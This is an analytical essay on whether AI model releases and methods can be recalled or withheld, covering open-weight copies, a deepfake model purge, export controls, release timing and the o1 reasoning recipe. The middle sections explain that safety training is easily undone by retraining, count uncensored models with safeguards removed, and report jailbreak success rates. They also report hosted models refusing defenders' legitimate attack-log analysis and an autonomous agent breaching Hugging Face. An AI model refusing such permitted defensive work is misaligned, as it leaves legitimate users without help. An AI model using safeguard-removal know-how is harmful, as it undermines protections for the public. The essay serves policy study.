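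Public copying is easier to measure than private copying. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) traces which models on Hugging Face were derived from which others. Of 33,870 models that other people had built on, 1,612 (about 5%) had since disappeared from the site, but their descendants remained and revealed that they were missing. When a model had descendants, their combined downloads usually exceeded its own, often by a large margin. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads went to models that people had altered at least twice since the original.

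In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for language models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. It found 3,471 published between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 for each original. Compressed copies store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer. On GitHub, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that used or recommended uncensored models and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious.

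These counts are rough, because an AI model did the sorting, nobody checked a sample by hand, and 10a Labs did not look at private collections or Chinese hosting sites. But they suggest that a takedown would achieve the most by targeting the accounts that make compressed copies. Just three accounts had made 52% of those copies. More than a thousand accounts had produced the altered models, most of them only one each, so chasing the producers would be slow. One of the three accounts, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after the company had collected its data, but 10a Labs reports that further copies of those models remained in circulation.

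A hosting site that acted against the few big repackagers would therefore make these models less convenient to get. This could limit their use, since the number of applications rose more with the supply of easy-to-install copies than with the number of altered models. Determined users could still get the models, and other people could take over the repackaging.

### The purge of image models

The largest recall so far involved image generators. People can download a general image model and train it a little further on photographs of one person, producing a small add-on file that makes the model good at depicting that person. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted almost 35,000 such variants available to the public, nearly all on the site Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of more than 400 times each.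 Of 2,000 variants examined more closely, 96% depicted women, and many of the descriptions indicated that the purpose was to make sexual images without consent.

In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people. It deleted at least 50,000 models. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that Civitai acted partly because of new laws and partly because of pressure from payment companies. The table above does not include this kind of pressure, which may have had more effect than any takedown notice in this section.

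But users had some warning and organised an archive. Hundreds of people in a chat group shared files they had saved and uploaded them to Hugging Face under generic names such as "Test model". By July a reporter had found more than 5,000 there, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The archivists had also built a website where visitors could enter a deleted model's name and get a link to its new location.

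The reporter found the files using digital fingerprints, short codes computed from a file's contents that stay the same when the file is renamed. Researchers at the University of Zurich had recorded the fingerprints of the deleted models. A hosting site could use the same list to block exact copies automatically, but even a slight change to a file gives it a new fingerprint. Hugging Face did not answer the reporter's questions. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that a later check of accounts that shared similar tools found some or all of the content gone but most of the accounts still there.

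The purge made the models much harder for a casual user to find. The copies on Hugging Face amounted to about a tenth of what Civitai had deleted, and a search there for a celebrity's name would not have turned them up. But *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) notes that the ban did nothing about files people had already downloaded, and a new variant takes only about 15 minutes to make on a good home computer. There will be new variants to delete for as long as the general image models are available.

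### Why safeguards do not travel with the weights

If nobody can recall a model, the next best thing would be to publish one that stays safe no matter who runs it. The safeguards on hosted models mostly cannot ensure this. Some are separate programs that read each request and answer and block the dangerous ones. A developer can publish these filters with the weights, and honest businesses may be glad to have them, but somebody running a private copy can leave them out.

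Other safeguards are in the weights themselves. After a model has learned from a huge body of text, the developer trains it further to refuse certain requests. This training mostly suppresses what the model knows rather than erasing it, so anyone who has the weights can undo the suppression. The non-profit EleutherAI says in *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of its research, that such suppression is plausibly effective only where users must go through an interface that the developer monitors.

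Researchers have designed training methods meant to resist tampering, but the UK AI Security Institute says people can easily undo the current ones within minutes. Özcan and colleagues cite evidence that well-meaning users can also weaken a model's safeguards without noticing when they retrain it for a harmless purpose.

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training on enough data will defeat any model's safeguards. They think developers can only hope to make this too burdensome for most attackers, so safeguards are best compared by how much work it takes to defeat them.

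### Leaving the dangerous material out

On that measure, the most successful approach is to stop the model from ever learning dangerous things. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a multi-stage filter that removes text related to biological threats from training data. They then trained several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch and attacked those trained on filtered data by training them further on the kind of text the filter had removed.

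The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Safeguards added after the main training usually fail within a few dozen steps, and filtering outperformed the existing ones by a factor of more than ten. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

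Casper said in a University of Oxford announcement (2025) that the resulting model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". That seems too strong. The experiment measured resistance up to a certain amount of retraining, and a well-funded attacker might do more. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for example through a search tool. Such a model might therefore still help someone who has already found the right documents, though it is less useful to someone who knows nothing.

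Later results are mixed. OpenAI's researchers tried a form of filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the method matter a great deal, but developers publish too little about their filters for a precise comparison. From the studies so far, they judge that filtering works when it removes an entire field of science or engineering, but works poorly for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. How to filter hacking knowledge is unsolved, because people who defend computer systems need much the same knowledge as people who attack them.

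*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) combined filtering the training data with repeatedly pushing the model away from the unwanted knowledge while it learned everything else. The study used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and measured how much medical text a model needed afterwards to predict such text as well as an ordinary, unfiltered model. A model with 1 billion weights trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text as one protected by filtering alone. The method makes the model somewhat worse at other things, but this trade-off improved as the models got larger.

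That is a big improvement, but the test model was tiny by current standards, and nobody has yet shown that the result holds for a leading model. Both methods reduce what a developer irreversibly gives away, but the developer has to apply them before release, and they don't affect models that people have already downloaded.

### Hardware and age

Two things limit the harm from a model that nobody can recall. It may be too big for most people to run, and better models will eventually replace it.

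The most capable open models need several expensive chips working together, so most individuals can't run them without renting the machines. But the hardware requirements tend to fall once a model is out. Mondaq reported that soon after the LLaMA leak, users were running the largest version, with 65 billion weights, on a single data-centre chip and a 13-billion-weight version on a laptop. Many models are also small to begin with. About 41% of the files that 10a Labs catalogued had 3 to 8 billion weights, which is small enough for an ordinary gaming computer.

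Some dangers from released models fade faster than others. If a model is good at finding software flaws, defenders can run it too, and as they fix what it finds, it becomes less useful to attackers every year. By contrast, human biology hardly changes, so a model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen would be about as dangerous ten years later, unless vaccines or other defences had improved. It might even be more dangerous if people had found better ways to get results out of old models.

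Old image models can stay in use for years. Hawkins and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, still had over 3 million downloads a month more than two years later, although newer models made better pictures. An old model is good enough to make a fake sexual image that humiliates someone, so waiting for models to become obsolete does little to prevent this kind of harm.

### When people depend on a model

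Even where a government could force people to give up a model, it might find doing so too disruptive. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often go through many stages of modification and redistribution, frequently in more than one country, and that their users are hard to track. By the time a danger is discovered, a model may be part of products whose makers never dealt with its developer.

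Some companies could probably switch quickly, since replacing one general-purpose model with another can require changing only a few settings. Switching would take much longer for a company that has trained the model on its own data, built several products around it and tested them all. Its suppliers' software may also contain the same model without anyone having listed it.

A government can still give companies a reason to switch, for instance by barring the model from public contracts. This can work because companies can be located, take legal advice and have contracts to lose. But any late recall would be most effective against law-abiding businesses and least effective against the people behind the malicious applications that 10a Labs found, who have no reason to comply. The longer a government waits, the more honest users lose by complying, much as in Alfour's account of a technology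 that people could still switch off but no longer want to.

### What export controls can still reach

Export controls require companies to get a government licence before they send certain goods or technology abroad. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department tried to extend them to the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It exempted open-weight models because it judged that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks at the time, and in May it moved to drop the whole rule. In any case, a licence would have to come before publication, because afterwards anyone abroad can download the weights and the government has no single exporter to stop.

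A law that required licences for publishing weights might also conflict with the US Constitution's protection of free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but advises legislators to include free speech protections anyway.

After a model's weights are released, a government can still restrict the developer and the companies that host the model. During 2026 the Trump administration considered putting Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and making American companies liable if they host Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models, according to another essay in Lawfare. By mid-October the government had blacklisted no one over the matter,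 as Zhou reports, and was relying more on procurement bans and on competition from American models. A blacklisting would make it harder for Moonshot to do business and perhaps to build its next model, but the Kimi weights already on American computers would still work.

Chips are easier to control than files because only a few companies can make the advanced ones and nobody can copy them over the internet. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres anywhere in the world that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. It also adds licence requirements for shipping such chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because buyers there might pass them on (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

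Rules of this kind could make it slower and more expensive to train the next large model, or to run a published one for millions of users. An essay in Just Security argues that they may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI, because open releases have spread the work around the world. The rules also don't affect models small enough to run on a laptop, which make up a large share of the altered copies that 10a Labs counted.

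## Does withholding weights help if others will get them anyway?

Because attempts to recall published weights fail, a developer that wants to keep its options open has to withhold the weights from the start. Even then, it keeps those options only if nobody else publishes an equivalent model while it waits.

The worked example can be extended to include rivals. Waiting one period still shows whether the model is dangerous, but there is now a probability *r* that a rival publishes an equally useful and equally risky model during the wait. If no rival does, waiting is worth 9. If one does, the test result comes too late to matter. People then get the second period's benefit of 10 and face the expected loss of 15, regardless of who released the model, for a total of −5. On average, waiting is therefore worth 9(1 − *r*) − 5*r*, or 9 − 14*r*. Releasing now is still worth 5, assuming that a second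 model with the same danger makes things no worse, so waiting is better only if *r* is below about 0.29.

If the rival is certain to publish, waiting is worth 10 less than releasing, which is the first period's benefit. The possible damage of 150 no longer affects the choice, because it is equally likely either way. But this assumes the rival would publish whatever the developer did. If the rival might hold back after seeing the developer do so, refusing to release has a further benefit that the formula leaves out.

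### Risk compared with what?

A release's *marginal risk* is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do without it. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued that people should judge an open model against its substitutes, and OpenAI judged gpt-oss by this standard. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) turns the idea into a mathematical model.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that this standard keeps shifting. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without publishing comparable safety tests. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten successive releases each add 5% to what an attacker can do, each looks marginal, but together they add 63%. Each developer may be right that its own release adds little, but nobody decides whether the total increase is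 acceptable.

Marginal risk is still the right quantity for a single developer to estimate, since one developer can't prevent what others have already done. But marginal risk doesn't determine what a group of developers should do together.

### Whom does withholding delay?

Commey divides the "others" who might get withheld weights anyway into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may be able to steal the weights, train an imitation on a hosted model's answers or use a foreign model. Defenders, including the many people who maintain widely used software, often lack these options. Opportunistic attackers would misuse a model only if it were easy to get.

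In his model, if a laboratory withholds its weights, each group has its own constant daily chance of finding an adequate substitute. His baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−rate × *t*). After one year, that is 39% for adversaries and 50% for defenders.

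A release gives everybody the model at once, so it helps a group only to the extent that the group would otherwise still lack one. If the model is equally useful for attack and defense, releasing it adds 0.39 units of expected capability to the adversaries after one year and 0.50 to the defenders. Commey assumes that the model is somewhat more useful for attack (1.10 against 0.95), which changes the figures to 0.43 and 0.47. Withholding the model for a year would still deprive the defenders of slightly more capability than the adversaries.

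This result is fragile, though. On the same numbers, release helps adversaries more than defenders at any point in about the first seven months, because hardly anyone has a substitute yet and the model's greater usefulness for attack matters more. Commey also gives a case in which defenders find substitutes much faster than adversaries, where release helps adversaries 3.7 times as much as defenders. Opportunistic attackers gain almost the full usefulness of the model in any case, since they had little chance of getting a substitute.

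Withholding weights sometimes obstructs defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the hosted commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. As Commey points out, nobody ran a controlled comparison, so it isn't clear how much the open model helped. A hosted service with an emergency mode for verified responders might have worked as well.

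Commey compares policies by adding up the benefits and harms over time, giving less weight to later ones, and then subtracting a one-off penalty for losses that arise because nobody can recall the weights. In the baseline, this penalty is 0 for a hosted model, 0.38 for a release with default safeguards and 0.52 for a release with minimal restrictions. He then tries 2,048 combinations of assumptions about factors such as speed, misuse and benefits.

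| Policy | Baseline score (higher is better) | Share of combinations where it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model hosted | −1.46 | 18% |
| Give it to chosen defenders first, then publish | −1.07 | 31% |
| Publish now with safeguards | −1.11 | 44% |
| Publish now with minimal restrictions | −1.96 | 7% |

Each policy is best for some combinations of inputs. The share of combinations in which a policy is best depends heavily on the ranges Commey chose to search, and is not a probability. Hosting is best in 8% of combinations when the ranges are narrower and 32% when they are wider. The inputs are also illustrative assumptions, since nobody has measured how quickly adversaries or defenders find substitutes.

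The one-off cost matters a great deal for irreversible steps. If it rose from 0.38 to more than about 0.73 for a release with safeguards, with everything else unchanged, hosting would beat immediate publication. Someone who thinks a release could contribute to a catastrophe would choose a far larger number. Commey takes the cost of catastrophe as given, so his model can't resolve a disagreement about it, but it does show that slow defenders and fast adversaries aren't enough to justify a release.

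### How far behind are open models?

The best evidence on how soon others will get a capability is how long open-weight models take to match the best closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months in general ability for the first part of 2026, and six to seven months in hacking ability as of October. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a slightly shorter lag in hacking that July. The leading open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

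The newest figures, from 3 December 2026, are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which measures each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score on a general index. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared since. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

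These estimates may understate the lag for two reasons. Developers can prepare a model for well-known public tests, and *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones. Companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, as Raschka notes. If they hold back their strongest models for longer, the measured lag will shrink even if the real lag doesn't.

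The lag gives a rough idea of *r*. If equivalent open models arrive at a constant rate, as in Commey's model, and take four months on average, the chance that one has arrived passes 29% after about six weeks. With an average of six and a half months, it takes between nine and ten weeks. These estimates still depend on the invented payoffs. A wait shorter than a full period would also give up less, so a developer could probably justify waiting somewhat longer. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss by about three weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published GLM-5.3 after two weeks of testing with vetted security partners. The existence of substitutes is a poor argument against testing a model for a month, though it is a good argument against withholding one for years.

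That others will get the weights anyway is also a poor argument for whoever is about to publish the best open model. When Z.ai was deciding whether to publish GLM-5.3 in August 2026, no other open-weight model was as good at hacking. The better closed models were all hosted, so for many attackers they were not substitutes. The lag between closed and open models is short because a few companies, several of them Chinese, keep deciding to publish.

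### The most optimistic developer decides

Any one of those companies can end the wait for all the others. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why this leads to too many releases even when everybody means well. They consider several agents who care only about the common good and who can each take a step that would affect the rest. If each agent acts on its own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best for everyone, which they call the *unilateralist's curse*.

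Suppose that publishing a certain model would do more harm than good, and that each developer able to publish it has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. With one developer, the chance of a mistaken release is 10%. With five who judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes it is 41%, and with twenty it is 88%. The developers who judged correctly can't undo the release. If the developers all rely on the same tests and make the same errors, the chance stays closer to 10%.

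*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Experienced bidders allow for this by bidding less. Similarly, a developer who sees several equally well-informed rivals decline to publish should take that as some evidence that they are right. The evidence is weak if the rivals have other reasons to decline, such as protecting income from their hosted models.

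Bostrom and colleagues recommend a *principle of conformity*, under which agents give weight to what the others think before acting alone. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* replies that unilateral action has mostly been beneficial, and that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not support the principle. This is a serious objection to conformity in general, because many valuable discoveries would have come later if the discoverers had waited for agreement. It seems weaker for irreversible steps, because when an astronomer published a false theory, others could correct the error afterward and little was lost.

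Because many developers can publish, restraint by one of them is less useful, but a rule that binds all of them is more useful, provided that it covers the most optimistic one.

### Using the delay to prepare

Another response is to accept that capabilities will spread and prepare for it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor favour *resilience*, strengthening society's ability to prevent and absorb harm from any source, over efforts to keep AI in a few trusted hands. They argue that such efforts are hard to enforce and leave everyone dependent on those few hands. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, proposed the related idea of *adaptation buffers* in the same year. A dangerous capability usually takes some time to become cheap and widely available after a leading laboratory first develops it, and she argued that governments and companies should use that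 time to build defences.

On this view, a temporary refusal can be worth a lot even if it is certain to fail eventually. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find software flaws and build complete attacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report for Anthropic that the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. In August, less than five months after the Mythos announcement, GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available in an open-weight model. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests.

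In Commey's model, such a head start benefits defenders only if they finish deploying their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. In the baseline, a selected defender takes about five months on average, and a six-month head start gives a 60% chance of success. Even an unlimited head start gives only 72%, because adversaries may still find a substitute first. If defenders take two years on average and adversaries three months, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time.

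After finding a flaw, defenders also have to repair it and get the repair to users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied the time between the makers of the Firefox browser publishing a repair and users receiving it. GLM-5.3 could use the published repairs to work out how to attack users who didn't have them yet, for roughly $1,000 per attack. Software makers can respond by delivering updates faster. But hospitals and factories often can't update their machines quickly, so the same delay before others get the weights might help them much less.

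The aftermath of GLM-5.3's release is the closest thing to a test of the resilience view. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had written that if Mythos itself had leaked in April, existing trouble would have accelerated and the world would have been "more or less fine". A wave of serious flaw disclosures then followed, which people called Black October. Lambert largely stands by his view but admits "I'm nervous about it". He thinks security teams are under strain because they are doing their job.

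The evidence so far favours him over those who predicted outright disaster. But it is weaker evidence about the effects of a leak in April than it seems, because by August defenders had already had Mythos for months and had found thousands of flaws. If the restriction helped, that would be one reason the later open release did less damage.

Resilience is harder to achieve in biology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that a capable enough model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. Özcan and colleagues propose stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would help whether or not developers withhold weights. But a buffer of a few months is probably too short to build most of the other defences.

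### Who controls what is withheld?

Withholding a model also leaves its developer in control of it. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies have to rent essential tools from a handful of companies and can't inspect or adapt them. Project Glasswing is a fair example, because Anthropic chose who got the strongest defensive tool available and left out its rival OpenAI. Members included Amazon, Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

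A company that withholds weights also keeps its subscription income, whether or not the delay makes anyone safer. For this reason, critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suspect that calls for more scrutiny of open models could lead to regulatory capture, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported. Companies that favour openness have interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models, and Commey notes that a company can publish a model to undercut a competitor's product while other people suffer the harm from misuse.

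Publishing weights also spreads control less evenly than the critics sometimes suggest. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, far more than a small hospital or a volunteer programmer has. AI Frontiers acknowledges that perhaps only a few wealthy companies will be able to build such models, and that those companies may stop sharing them. People who favour restriction can also answer the objection that it concentrates control by proposing access for more trusted users. Commey suggests, for instance, that operators of critical infrastructure could keep a vetted model on their own machines without anyone publishing its weights.

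The dispute became public in July 2026 with an industry letter against broad restrictions on open models, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" but argues that a ban is the wrong response, because defenders need models as good as the attackers' and relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Google and OpenAI signed soon afterwards. Anthropic was the only leading laboratory to decline to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

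Anthropic doesn't want a ban either. In a statement that month, Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said barring American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Anthropic instead supports tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale copying of closed models, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei rejected the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and said tests before release should settle such questions.

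The two sides are therefore closer than the argument over signatures suggests. Even AI Frontiers, which favors permitting powerful open models by default, would accept a requirement for outside evaluation before release. They differ mainly over what should happen when the evidence is unclear. The Nvidia letter calls for protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms". That is reasonable for a hosted model, but with published weights the first real harm would come after the commitment point.

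Amodei also said that testing would have to be global to work, and that even the Chinese government would need to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too. Without China, a strict American rule could delay American releases but leave *r* almost unchanged.

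## Can a published method be withdrawn or forgotten?

A company that keeps a model's weights private may still publish how it trained them. Nobody can take back a published method once people have read it. But a paper rarely contains everything its writers know. Readers can learn from it that something is possible, how to do it, and some of the practical skill required.

A single sentence is enough to spread the knowledge that something is possible, and rivals who read it learn that trying won't be a waste of money. The owner of a recipe can keep it private for a while, even while selling the product. Practical skill mostly stays with the people who have done the work, and it spreads as they teach others or change jobs. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who define such *tacit knowledge* as knowledge that nobody has put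 into words, and that perhaps nobody can.

### Neutrons and bird flu

In early 1939 physicists had just learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction could follow, and perhaps a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then in New York, wanted to keep Nazi Germany from learning whether it did. He came close, according to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976). Szilard's circle proposed that physicists send their papers to journals to establish who was first, but delay printing and share the manuscripts only with cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two leading British physicists agreed to support the plan, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts.

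Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had already reported that splitting uranium releases neutrons when, in April 1939, it rejected a plan to withhold further results. It did so partly because it doubted that everyone would comply and feared losing credit and funding to those who didn't. On 22 April it published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Germany soon wrote to their government about uranium, and George Thomson decided to warn the British government.

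A narrower attempt at secrecy the following year worked much better. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could be used to build a reactor. Fermi thought secrecy absurd but kept the result private when a senior colleague asked him to. German scientists measured carbon themselves, got the answer wrong, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, which they never got enough of. Secrecy worked here because it hid a single result and because the Germans made a mistake that nobody could have counted on.

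The second case began after the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta in September 2011 that his team had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread among ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's laboratories had similar findings. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025), a board that advises the US government recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the two teams' papers without the details that would help someone misuse them. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* explains that authorised researchers would still have received the full methods.

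The board made this recommendation public in December and reversed it in March 2012. It voted unanimously to publish a revised version of one paper in full, and 12 to 6 to do the same for the other. Removing details could have kept only the method secret, because it was already public knowledge that the experiment had worked.

According to Epstein, from 2013 the US health department reviewed such experiments before funding them, and approved them only if the researchers expected to share the results widely. For this work, the commitment point had therefore moved from publication to funding.

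### How long did the reasoning recipe stay secret?

OpenAI announced its o1 model, which works through problems at length, on 12 September 2024. The model learned to do this through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the successful kinds more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 kept improving with more training and with more time to think, but did not explain how to train such a model. The company also hid o1's raw reasoning from users and showed them a summary, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason.

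Rivals knew from the day o1 was released that its approach worked and that more computing power improved it. Alibaba released a reasoning model, QwQ, in November 2024. In December, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) set out a roadmap for reproducing o1. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and described how it was trained in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics contest, compared with 79.2% for a December version of o1. It was behind o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5% to 75.7%) and well behind on short factual ones.

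The core of the recipe is simple. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and a program checks whether each is correct and in the right format. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of the 16 are correct, the correct answers score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the high-scoring answers more likely, while limiting how far the model can change at once. An early version called R1-Zero, trained this way without human examples of reasoning, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the contest.

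DeepSeek later put the cost of this training at $294,000, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour. That figure excludes the cost of the 671-billion-weight model that the training started from. The replication was not completely independent either. The starting model had been trained on web pages that contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it did not add such answers deliberately at that stage. The scoring method came from a paper DeepSeek's researchers had published in 2024.

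With those reservations, outsiders needed about four months to match o1 in mathematics. o1 led Epoch AI's general capability index for just over three months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. That was still the second-longest lead of any model since GPT-4's launch. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?*, in each era of language models one laboratory jumps ahead and the others work out what it did.

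The method stayed exclusive for only four months after everyone knew it was possible. OpenAI had it for some time before the announcement, and might have kept it exclusive for longer by saying nothing. But a company can hardly sell a model that reasons well without revealing that such a model is possible, so commercial secrecy will usually protect only the method and the skill needed to use it.

DeepSeek's publication ended OpenAI's lead and also let anyone with a good starting model try the recipe. Without it, a few well-staffed laboratories could probably have worked out the recipe for themselves within months. DeepSeek also released smaller models, which it had trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by its own models. The smallest had 1.5 billion weights. *RLVE* (2025), a later paper on reinforcement learning, cites a project called DeepScaleR, in which a model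 of that size surpassed o1-preview, the version OpenAI first released, according to the project's title.

### Why efficiency gains compound

A published method also reduces the computing power needed to train later models. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year as methods improve. These gains multiply, so if one method halves the computing power needed and another cuts it to a third, using both can cut it to a sixth, and later researchers start from that lower requirement.

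Suppose training a model to reach some ability costs $100 million today and chip prices stay the same. If the computing needed falls threefold a year, the training run will cost about $11 million in two years and $410,000 in five. Many more companies, and eventually criminal groups, could afford it then. At the sixtyfold rate, the run would cost less than $500 after three years, so the sixtyfold estimate can hardly describe a lasting trend.

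By the same arithmetic, one laboratory can delay the others only briefly by keeping a method secret. If other laboratories' costs are falling threefold a year, withholding a method that halves costs delays them by about seven and a half months. At the sixtyfold rate, the delay is two months. A delay of several years would require many laboratories to withhold many methods.

Better methods help newcomers most in reaching older abilities. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the computing needed for modest abilities had fallen by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period it studied, partly through methods that developers kept private. At the frontier, larger training runs mattered much more. A newcomer with a small budget therefore can't easily take the lead, but this offers little protection if an ability several years behind the frontier is already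 dangerous.

Some methods help large laboratories more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the gains it measured to the switch to the Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all language models now use. That share is calculated on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of computing. In very small training runs, all the tested improvements combined reduced the computing needed by a factor of only about 8.

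Private methods can also keep followers behind for longer. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, with about a fifth of the training computation. Other developers don't get that saving until they discover how OpenAI achieved it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) says such secrets could greatly slow smaller developers, but argues that those developers will still catch up eventually if the field shares some of its progress.

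### Could people forget how to do it?

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) makes the best case that a technology can be lost. It uses the history of nuclear weapons and the recollections of designers to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to building the weapons. If design stopped and the designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in an important but qualified sense. Anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the technology.

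Their newspaper summary in The Independent gives an example from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. Ritchie (2023) applies the idea to disarmament in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*. He thinks governments can make disarmament harder to reverse by letting this knowledge erode, along with the institutions and materials around it.

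A secret American experiment in the 1960s points the other way. The Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources, and they succeeded, as Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* recounts. But they did not have to produce the plutonium or build the device. The experiment is therefore good evidence that keeping the design secret was a weak barrier, though much weaker evidence about how much skill it takes to build a bomb.

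The argument for uninvention applies only partly to AI, because a program does much the same thing on any suitable computer, without the skilled machinist that a blueprint still needs. Researchers can also write down much of their craft. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the exact settings for its training, and reports that one of them makes the model worse if set too low and can make training unstable if set too high. Someone trying to reproduce o1 without the paper would have had to learn this by expensive trial and error.

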